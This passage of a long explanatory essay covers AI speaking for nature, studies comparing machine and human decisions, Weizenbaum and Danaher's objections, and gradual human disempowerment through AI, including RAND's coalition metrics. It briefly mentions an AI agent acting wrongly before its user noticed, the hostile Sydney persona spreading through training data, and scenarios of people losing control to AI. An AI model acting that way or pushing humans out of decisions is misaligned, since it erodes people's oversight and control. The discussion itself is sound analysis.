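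It is also unclear whether the gorillas benefited. The Brookings article, written by people who helped lead a working group on extending the scheme to 100 species by 2030, mentions encouraging early results but gives no figures for the animals' health or safety. Rwanda's gorilla population was growing by 3% a year, and ExplorersWeb credits intensive conservation for earlier increases, so further growth would not prove that the wallets worked. The money came from existing conservation funds. Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation* called the project "still in its infancy", which seems fair. Tehanu plans further trials with elephants in India and ancient beech trees in Romania.

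### What "intelligence" covers

Sceptics may doubt that people, machines and forests are intelligent in the same sense. According to proto.life, "intelligence" has at least 71 documented definitions. Bridle told an interviewer that everything is intelligent and that people can learn from all of it, and confirmed when asked that this includes a chair.

If the definition of intelligence is broad enough to include a chair, calling a forest intelligent gives nobody a reason to consult it. Narrower senses of the word also differ from case to case. An octopus trying to open a jar has its own goal and changes its method when the first one fails. A chatbot may solve a harder problem, but people gave it the task. A forest can recover from a fire, but it is doubtful that the forest as a whole is trying to do anything. We can call all of this problem-solving, but what we learn about one case may not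 hold for the others.

Bridle can reply that the breadth is deliberate, because they think intelligence belongs to relationships rather than to things. That position is consistent, but it gives us no way to tell which relationships should affect a decision.

Kite gives a better reply when she says that she is not arguing about which beings show enough intelligence to deserve a relationship, because the question does not arise in Lakota thought. Pechawis makes a similar point about Cree grammar, in which a record player is animate and a radio is inanimate, but neither ranks above the other. Rights in Western law don't depend on intelligence either, since companies can own property and sue. A gorilla has an interest in not being shot, however intelligent it is. The case for counting nature's interests is stronger without the claim that all of nature is intelligent.

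### Speaking for a river

If a council appoints an AI to speak for a river, the AI's output will depend on the data and instructions its makers gave it, so an AI built by a dam company may favor dams.

The gorilla project had a milder form of this problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says that Tehanu used AWS and Anthropic technology, with support from Adastra, to combine academic research with observations of gorillas. The model's account of what gorillas want therefore came largely from people who study them. The Brookings article suggests that gorillas might request extra security against poachers, as well as mobile phones and sensors to collect data on their well-being. The security plainly serves the gorillas, but the phones and sensors also serve a company that needs data, and the gorillas cannot say whether they would have preferred something else, such as more bamboo.

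Pechawis has the same worry on a larger scale. He fears powerful AIs that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous people and to environmental collapse. Indigenous people could respond by building their own AI, but he points out that they make up only 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so they would produce a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

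Supporters can reply that human representatives are biased too. New Zealand's Parliament recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017, and two people now act on its behalf, one chosen by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. They have loyalties and blind spots but can still speak for the river, and perhaps a machine can too.

The comparison with a guardian is a weaker argument for using a machine than it seems. A guardian can explain a decision to the people who appointed them, and can be ashamed of it. ExplorersWeb quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, which said that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Even the Brookings article asks for rules to make sure the human trustees behave responsibly, so it evidently doesn't expect AI to replace them.

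A more modest use of AI is to advise guardians. Sensors could alert them to pollution released at night, and guardians could compare forecasts from two models built by opposing sides. Animals' behavior can also help correct a model to some extent. If the software predicts that gorillas will welcome a new watering hole and they stay away, the prediction was probably wrong. A river's flow and chemistry also provide evidence, but they don't show what the river would prefer, if it prefers anything.

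### Consent and negotiation

Ecosystems cannot accept or refuse terms. This is a problem for Lewis and colleagues, who quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr. on seeking covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis". It is hard to say what would count as a forest's agreement. The gorillas did not ask for their wallets, and ExplorersWeb points out that under Ledgard's proposal an AI could hire bodyguards for a giraffe without involving the giraffe.

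Lovelock thought people would face the same difficulty with machines. He found negotiation between people and cyborgs "almost impossible to imagine", because we would seem as slow as plants to such fast beings. The human partners in his account would have no more say than plants do now.

A baby cannot consent or instruct a lawyer, so the law has long required a guardian to act in the baby's interest. The Whanganui River's representatives act for it in a similar way, and Seidler and colleagues cite Ecuador's constitution, which since 2008 has given nature a right to restoration. On this view, a forest's inability to speak for itself is a reason to appoint somebody to defend it. Biological symbiosis, such as that between fig trees and wasps, does not require consent either.

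It is a good reply, but it makes nature a ward that people decide for, not a partner they must negotiate with. Kite would reject the premise. Her grandfather describes stones as ancestors that speak through him, and she thinks there are right and wrong ways to conduct such relationships. People who share her tradition have a practice to follow, but a government that must also answer to citizens who don't share it still needs a way to choose when two people report different wishes from the same river.

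### Power, water and mines

AI also uses up some of what the living world needs, which makes the partnership look more like parasitism than mutualism. The International Energy Agency's April 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would consume about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. It also estimated that they consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used in supplying their energy.

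These figures cover all data centres, which also handle email, films and bank payments. A program that recognizes a few dozen gorillas accounts for almost none of the total, and if it helps rangers stop a single poacher, it may well be worth the electricity. But this argument applies to the gorilla program, and little of it extends to AI in general. Worldwide averages also hide local damage, because a data centre may draw its water from a valley that is already dry.

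The purpose of an AI system can matter more than how much electricity it uses. Bridle's book discusses Epirus, a mountainous region of northern Greece where an energy company used AI to search for oil. An efficient model that finds a new oilfield could do far more harm than an inefficient one that writes poems.

Today's AI systems do not protect the climate to keep themselves running, so Lovelock's hope that machines will do so for their own sake does not resolve these concerns. The companies that run these systems have an interest in a habitable planet, but oil companies have the same interest, and it has not been enough to make them protect the climate.

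Kite addresses the objection more directly than the others. She writes that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines and stones that supply its materials, and that an ethical approach has to extend back to them. This would make some projects harder to justify, including well-meant ones. If a company offered the Whanganui's guardians a system to monitor their river, the guardians could reasonably ask which other river supplies the water to cool its computers.

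## The case for letting machines decide

Licklider left the final judgment to people, and so do the guardians who speak for the Whanganui River. Some people think this is a mistake wherever a machine judges better. If a radiologist overrules accurate software and misses a tumour, the patient is harmed. If a judge wrongly estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, a harmless person may sit in jail or a stranger may get hurt. Keeping a person in charge can therefore harm other people's health, finances or liberty, and anyone who insists on it should be able to say how many extra mistakes they would accept.

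Machines can also be more consistent than people. Two loan officers may treat the same applicant differently, and one officer may be stricter on Friday afternoon than on Monday morning. A fixed formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same figures. Chatbots are less consistent than a formula because they can give different answers to the same question.

Once a machine is built, using it for an extra case usually costs little, so it can also advise people who cannot afford an expert. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between a chatbot's advice and none. The chatbot could be much worse than a good lawyer and still help her, but it could also do her real harm if it gets a deadline wrong, because she has nobody to check it.

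### Clinicians and formulas

The oldest evidence for this position comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of combining the same facts to make a prediction about someone. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them the clinical and mechanical methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula combines them. To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, for instance, a psychologist might read his file and form an impression, while a clerk could add up points for his age and earlier convictions.

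Meehl had only about 20 studies, and they strongly favoured the formula. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured clinicians.

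In many of the other studies, the two methods were about equally accurate. These ties also support using the formula, because a clerk with a points table costs less than a psychologist.

One likely explanation is that people are good at gathering information but worse at combining it. A psychologist may notice that a prisoner has stopped writing to his family, which a formula can't include unless somebody records it. But she may then give that fact too much weight.

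A parole board can consult both a formula and a psychologist, but if the formula predicts that the prisoner will reoffend and the psychologist predicts that he won't, the board has to choose which prediction to follow. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with convincingly defending, against many objections, the view that the two methods really do compete.

However, this evidence covers only predictions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, which later events can prove right or wrong. Deciding whether a one-in-five chance of reoffending justifies keeping him in prison requires a judgment about what matters, and none of these studies showed that formulas make that judgment better than people do.

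### People and AI together

Meehl compared people with formulas, but most people who worry about AI today want the machine to advise and a person to decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

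Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second effect is small by convention, but it contradicts the expectation that a pair would beat both its members.

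Human-AI pairs did worse than their better member alone in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that AI can fill in while people supply the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

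Few of those experiments used generative AI, so they are now dated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one, and found much the same pattern.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
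| Pair compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

In the newer experiments, the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. This supports letting machines make some decisions, but there is less evidence for it than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also scored the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether the person was improving the result or making it worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. They included only peer-reviewed work, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably tested older models than people use now.

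The 2026 analysis is itself an example of letting machines decide. AI agents found 15,495 records, judged which papers qualified and extracted the figures. Updating such reviews by hand takes so much effort that researchers rarely do it, so the alternative to a machine's judgment was often to go without, as with the tenant and her chatbot. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from a different company audit samples of the agents' decisions, and it agreed with 90% of those based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. They caution that agreement between models does not prove accuracy, because different models may make similar errors.

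A hospital cannot decide what to do from these averages, because they mix different participants, tasks and measures of success. A gain in speed at one task counts alongside a gain in accuracy at another. Medical researchers also study AI in ways that do not test the case for removing the doctor. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had expert physicians assess a language model's answers to complex medical dilemmas, under both blinded and unblinded conditions. Such ratings can show whether doctors think the advice is good, but not whether patients do better when it overrides a doctor's own view. To test that, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar patients whose cases were decided by doctors alone, the model alone or the two together.

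### When an override helps

A competent person can make a good machine's results worse by overruling it. Suppose software sorts 100 scans into "healthy" and "diseased" and gets 90 right. A doctor reviews them and overrules the software on 15. She corrects five errors but also changes ten right answers to wrong ones, so the final number correct is 90 + 5 − 10 = 85.

The doctor did better than chance at finding the software's mistakes. She caught five of its ten errors in the 15 scans she overruled, while 15 scans picked at random would have included only one or two on average. But with two possible answers, overruling the software helps only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong, so she needed at least eight out of 15. With more than two possible answers, she might need more, because she could replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

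The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for people to improve its results by overruling it. If software classifies 99 of 100 scans correctly, a doctor who overrules it on two scans can at best correct the one error and introduce another, which leaves the score unchanged.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose the software had called all 15 of those scans healthy. The doctor then found five cases of disease that it had missed, but also raised ten false alarms. If the disease was cancer and the false alarms meant only a second scan, most patients would be glad she had intervened, even though the score fell. Advocates of machine decision can reply that designers could make the software just as cautious, but somebody would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer.

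Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the same problem with real people, who were asked to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. Since a review is either genuine or fake, people who saw the AI's answer must have overruled it about four more times per hundred reviews when it was right than when it was wrong.

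### What the person knows

Advocates of partnership can point to the same experiment, which also tested how well people identify birds, using the same design and pool of participants. The AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Across their whole sample, human-AI pairs did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when it was better (*g* = −0.54).

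A person may also have information that the machine lacks. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who has just heard that the professor broke his leg should ignore the prediction. But people see such exceptions too often. A parole officer may feel sure that certain prisoners are exceptions and be wrong about most of them. She needs to keep a record of these cases and check how they turned out.

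Partnership is a good answer to the case for letting machines decide when each side knows things the other lacks and the person can tell when to defer. That answer will apply less often as machines improve, because fewer tasks will be like the bird task and more will be like the hotel reviews. The 2026 figures also weaken it somewhat. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the person was, so the large gains for people who were already better than the machine did not clearly reappear.

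A more promising approach is to divide the work instead of having people and AI make the same decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those three could have been due to chance. In the larger body of evidence available by 2026, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the AI. This is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work also means accepting part of the case for machines, because the software makes some decisions alone, as when a hospital lets it clear routine scans and send the doubtful ones to a doctor.

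Nor do these experiments show whether doctors who stopped reading routine scans would keep the skill they need for the doubtful ones.

### Tasks that demand wisdom

Some critics accept that a machine may perform better than a person but still object to letting it decide. One of the first was Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some of his colleagues predicted that automated therapy would bring low-cost mental health care to everyone. Weizenbaum became a sceptic, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that people should not yet give computers tasks that demanded wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise.

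Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains Joseph Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation that someone can ultimately program. Choosing takes judgment, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In these terms, a computer could decide which of two treatments gives a patient more months to live, but only a person could choose whether the extra months are worth the pain.

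In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) raised an objection to letting computers decide that would hold even if they acquired wisdom. He saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, but he thought it would still be alien to some human affairs because a computer could not learn about the world as people do. He also opposed psychotherapy by computer even if it "cured" people, pointing out that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too but also does harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of human beings would do great damage to human culture.

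John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist whose hostile review of the book had provoked this response, was not persuaded. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) observed that deaf-blind people develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, so very different experience need not prevent understanding. He thought that lobotomy is no cure if it destroys essential parts of a patient's personality. He also asked whether a program that gave psychiatric treatment would be immoral if researchers tested it for efficacy and side-effects, as they do with medicines, though he considered work on such a program premature at the time.

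McCarthy's question is a good one because researchers could test part of Weizenbaum's fear by studying whether people who confide in a machine come to think of themselves as objects. The wider effect on culture is much harder to test, since it might appear only after millions of people had used such programs. A ban would also hurt people who cannot get a human therapist.

Defenders of machines often reply to critics that human decisions are opaque too. A judge, for example, may not know why she distrusted a witness. This does little to answer Weizenbaum, who complained that computers treat people as objects, not that they hide their reasons. A more relevant reply is that people treat one another as objects too. Weizenbaum admitted this, writing that many surgeons come to see their patients as things to cut and sew. But he thought a surgeon should keep some sense of the patient as a whole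 person, and we can blame a surgeon who fails to. It is unclear what the equivalent failure would be for a scanner.

Weizenbaum's objection is most convincing when people care who makes a decision as well as whether it is correct. A prisoner who asks for mercy wants somebody to consider what he has done and what he has become, and a machine would not give him that even if it reliably predicted what a merciful judge would say. The objection is much less convincing for counting blood cells or reading a scan. Most decisions in a hospital or court involve both kinds of task, so his distinction is more useful for dividing the work between people and computers than for deciding whether to exclude computers entirely.

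### The threat of algocracy

Decisions by public bodies raise a different worry, because people have to obey them. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for government by systems in which algorithms organize the information and limit how people can take part. John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, accepts that such systems can produce better results. His argument has three steps:

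1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here means the right to exercise authority over people. Danaher thinks it depends on both the results of a decision and the procedure used to reach it. He argues that if only results counted, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it led to more accurate verdicts.

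When a program selects taxpayers for an audit, Danaher says it isn't enough for them to know that it picks the people most likely to be evading tax. They need not follow every line of the code, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses. This is difficult in practice because companies and governments keep many systems secret. Systems that learn from data also generate their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain. Each program usually works on top of many others, so nobody understands the whole.

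Danaher considers several remedies and doubts that any would be enough by itself. Human review, which European law already required for some automated decisions, fails if the reviewer cannot understand the system either. If only specialists understand it, ordinary citizens have to defer to them instead. Giving everyone a personal AI to interpret the other machines would still leave most people dependent on whoever built it. Danaher also notes that when people and computers played chess as teams, the strongest teams did not have the strongest human players, who were too inclined to second-guess the computer. Citizens may likewise get better results by deferring to an AI assistant, but without understanding any more than before.

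Danaher does not want governments to dismantle their decision-making algorithms. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and algorithms can find evasion that their employees would miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' hidden biases, and that the privileged may prefer human officials because those biases favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build the same biases into software, but he thinks any gains in accuracy and fairness have to be weighed against the loss of understanding.

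The reply that human decisions are opaque too is more relevant here than it was to Weizenbaum. Citizens already live under decisions they cannot follow, from interest rates to drug approvals, and rely on experts to explain them. Danaher accepts this but calls it a compromise we should overcome if we can, and warns that the new technology may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

He is right that the reply proves less than it seems to. An official's inability to explain a decision is a fault, and it does not make a machine's unexplained decision legitimate. But a government often has to choose between an official and a program. If neither can give the real reasons for a decision, the more accurate one has the better claim to make it.

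Judges still differ from programs. A judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can reject those reasons even if they were not what really moved her. A biased judge affects the people who come before her, whereas one biased program may affect everyone in the country. But some formulas are easier to follow than any official's reasoning. A prisoner can read a points table, check the sum and argue that an old conviction for theft shouldn't count. Danaher's objection applies most strongly to systems that learn their own rules from vast amounts of data, and hardly at all to a points table. A government could therefore use a simpler formula, accepting some loss of accuracy so that people can contest its decisions.

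*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. The first point helps identify what to look for in an opaque system. But an office that uses an algorithm still has duties of its own, so the second point does not excuse the government. If a benefits office stops a family's payments, the family needs to know why in order to appeal, whether a clerk or a program did the calculation.

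## The case that people as a whole lose influence

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that act faster than people can correct them. Writing in *Science* two months after Licklider's paper appeared, he argued that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. Just as a driver may see a wall but brake too late to avoid it, people may work out what a machine is doing too late to stop it.

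Wiener also worried about giving machines goals that leave something out. If a government trained a machine on war games, and the scoring ignored something the country cared about, the machine might choose a policy that scored well but ruined the country. Andrew's gym agent made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale, and he too found out after it had acted.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that getting the purpose right, as Wiener advised, would not be enough. Even if every machine did what its owner asked, people as a whole could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, because each owner would have a good reason to replace people with machines and nobody would control the combined effect. This could happen without a plot by the machines or a sudden leap in their abilities. This collective loss differs from situational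 disempowerment, which concerns a single person whose beliefs, values or actions have gone astray.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument begins with the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

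Someone in a rich city can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People therefore produce and consume most of the economy's output.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. If AI can both decide what to calculate and do the calculation, workers may have no better job to move to. Wages would then stop being most people's main source of income, and unless governments redistributed money on an unprecedented scale, people would lose much of their power as consumers as well.

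Companies have several reasons to hand decisions and work to AI. A company that lets software choose its suppliers and investments may act faster and earn more than its rivals. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, while an expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. If a machine is expected to take over a job, young people may be discouraged from learning it, and firms from teaching it, long before the machine can do it.

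Workers might also get no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one possible path with a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. If the real economy followed that path, a decade of good pay would not be evidence that people's position was safe.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in terms borrowed from evolution. Recipes, customs and beliefs compete to spread, some by helping the people who hold them, as in mutualism, and others by exploiting their weaknesses, as in parasitism. Both kinds have always needed living people to carry them. This set a rough limit on the damage, because a belief that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with the communities that held it.

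AI could remove that limit, because machines can now write, select and pass on ideas. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. People could then prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is only a hint of what a culture carried mainly by machines might be like.

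Human culture could lose influence without appearing to decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have used modern tools to produce more elaborate art and build stronger ties between tribes, yet remain marginal within the states around them. People could likewise make more music and films than ever while having less effect on what others watch and believe.

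### A state that can manage without its citizens

Governments need citizens' taxes, and according to the historian Charles Tilly, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence helped make states more responsive. Governments also need people to staff the army, the police and the courts. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonizing his soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would have less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

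The nearest comparison is with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of heavy taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to be less involved in politics. But the comparison does not prove that democracy depends on taxes. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, although it already was one before it found the oil. Governments also pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote.

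These examples suggest that voting can protect people whom the economy does not need. However, a vote has an effect only if officials, judges and police act on the result, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the state's work too. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while relying on AI to suggest laws, draft them and explain what existing law means, in which case the public would lose influence even though it kept its formal authority.

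Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss in all three areas. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than they are today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to get land, energy or food because machines use these more profitably. Relative disempowerment is much easier to imagine resulting from the incentives companies and governments face now. Absolute disempowerment also requires that people lose their legal claims to wealth, or that those claims become worth very little.

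### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can help people or harm them. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so trouble in one area may provoke a correction from another. But tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that grows rich by replacing workers with AI could do the same to defeat laws that would slow the replacement.

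Solving one problem may create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would no longer be poor, but they would have less political power, because they would depend on the government for money and it would no longer depend on them for taxes. Similarly, if a government protected its citizens from manipulative AI by deciding what they could read, it would gain dangerous power over what they believed.

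The government in this example may still be worth trusting. People already depend on the state for courts and hospitals, and an income from a democratic government is better than no income. But the example shows that redistribution alone can't restore the bargaining power people have when others need their work.

### A way to count influence

It is hard to tell whether people as a whole are losing influence, because influence has no obvious unit. Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux tried to define one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organization. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

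In that theory, a coalition is a set of members of the group. It is decisive for a choice if its members can settle the matter when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- The distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle which choices.
- The size of minimal coalitions, or how few members are enough.
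- The composition of minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also identify three ways AI can reduce people's collective agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own and become part of the groups that decide. In agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide.

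### Five votes and twenty options

An invented example, not RAND's, shows how the three differ. Five people on a committee decide everything by majority vote. Any three can settle a question, and there are ten ways to pick three from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Now suppose AI systems with votes replace the members one at a time.

| Voting AIs among the five members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
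|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When five members decide by majority, any three can form a minimal winning coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If all five members are people, all ten coalitions are all-human. Replacing one person with an AI leaves four all-human coalitions, and replacing a second leaves one. The three remaining people can then be sure of getting their way only if they all agree. If they split two to one and both AIs side with the one, the larger group of people loses. Replacing a third person gives the AIs a majority.

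Under disenfranchisement, by contrast, the minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people. If two people leave the original committee and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can settle a question, so the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two and their number drops from ten to three.

A count of votes would not show agenda control. Suppose the committee keeps its five human members and has to pick one of 20 sites for a new school. An AI system with no vote first cuts the list to three, which rules out more sites than the committee will. Any three members can still choose among the sites on the shortlist, but even all five cannot choose one of the other 17.

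This assumes that the committee cannot send the shortlist back. If the members can see all 20 sites and reopen the list, they keep the power to choose any of them, though they may rarely use it. Human planning officers have also long drawn up shortlists for committees. AI may make the problem bigger if one system draws up shortlists for thousands of committees. If that system always left out sites near main roads, no committee would learn from another's choice that such sites were worth considering.

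People can also lose influence without getting a worse result. The AI might have listed the three sites the members would have liked best after weeks of study. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics show only who could have settled the matter, so somebody still has to judge whether the school is in the right place.

### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it can change anything unless one of its members wants them to. In the original committee, by contrast, ten different groups could each settle any question.

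The condition as stated does not mention AI, so a human dictator who decided everything alone would meet it. A committee of five AIs voting by majority would not meet it, because it would have ten minimal coalitions, even though people would have no power in it. An organization that watched only for the formal end state could therefore miss the loss of every human vote. It would also need to track who is in the coalitions, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

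In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that losing agency might feel like a convenience or a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier. Each act of delegation could make sense on its own, even if thousands or millions of them together left no human really deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many.

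The first of these signs is ambiguous. If doctors overrule their software less often each year, they may have stopped thinking about its answers, or they may be right to accept them because the software has improved. In the earlier example of the 100 scans, the doctor who overruled the software 15 times made the results worse. To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital would have to check whether doctors still caught the software's remaining errors.

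Boudreaux also says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations he never thought he could. This does not contradict his model, which is about collective decisions. Even if every member of a committee used AI to prepare better arguments, the committee could still be choosing from a list that none of them had drawn up.

### How experts rank the danger

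Experts on AI risk rank some other risks above loss of human agency. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study defined loss of human agency, one of the 24 risks it covered, as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control and autonomy.

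Loss of agency was not among the experts' top five risks for either severity or concern. For severity, they estimated how much harm each risk would cause over the next five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest averages (3.49 each), followed by power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44). For concern, all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance and unsafe use, a risk related to loss of agency, ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

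This is some evidence against treating gradual disempowerment as the most urgent danger from AI. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because a process that took 20 years might do little visible harm in the first five. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their severity scale, which runs up to more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, may be easier to apply to a cyberattack than to a slow social change.

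The list of risks also splits what Kulveit and colleagues treat as one process into separate risks. Competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest severity, covers races between developers and between states, and these races are among the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues expect to push people out of decisions. An expert who feared that process could have chosen power centralization or competitive dynamics instead of loss of agency.

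The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. But Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as expert belief rather than measured frequencies, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

### Decisions inside an AI company

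RAND's metrics would be harder to apply to a workplace than to a committee that votes. An AI company might report, for example, that its own model leads a third of its research projects, up from a tenth a year earlier. Boudreaux wants organizations to watch such trends, since each project handed over may look harmless by itself.

The figure would not show that the company's staff had lost a third of their decision-making power. Even when a model leads a project, staff may still make all the decisions about which projects to start and whether to release the results. If the company also had the model rate its own share of the work, the same errors could affect both the work and the rating. Finding out who decides would require knowing who can stop a project, who chooses the next one, and how often people choose something the model did not suggest.

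### Why not just stop?

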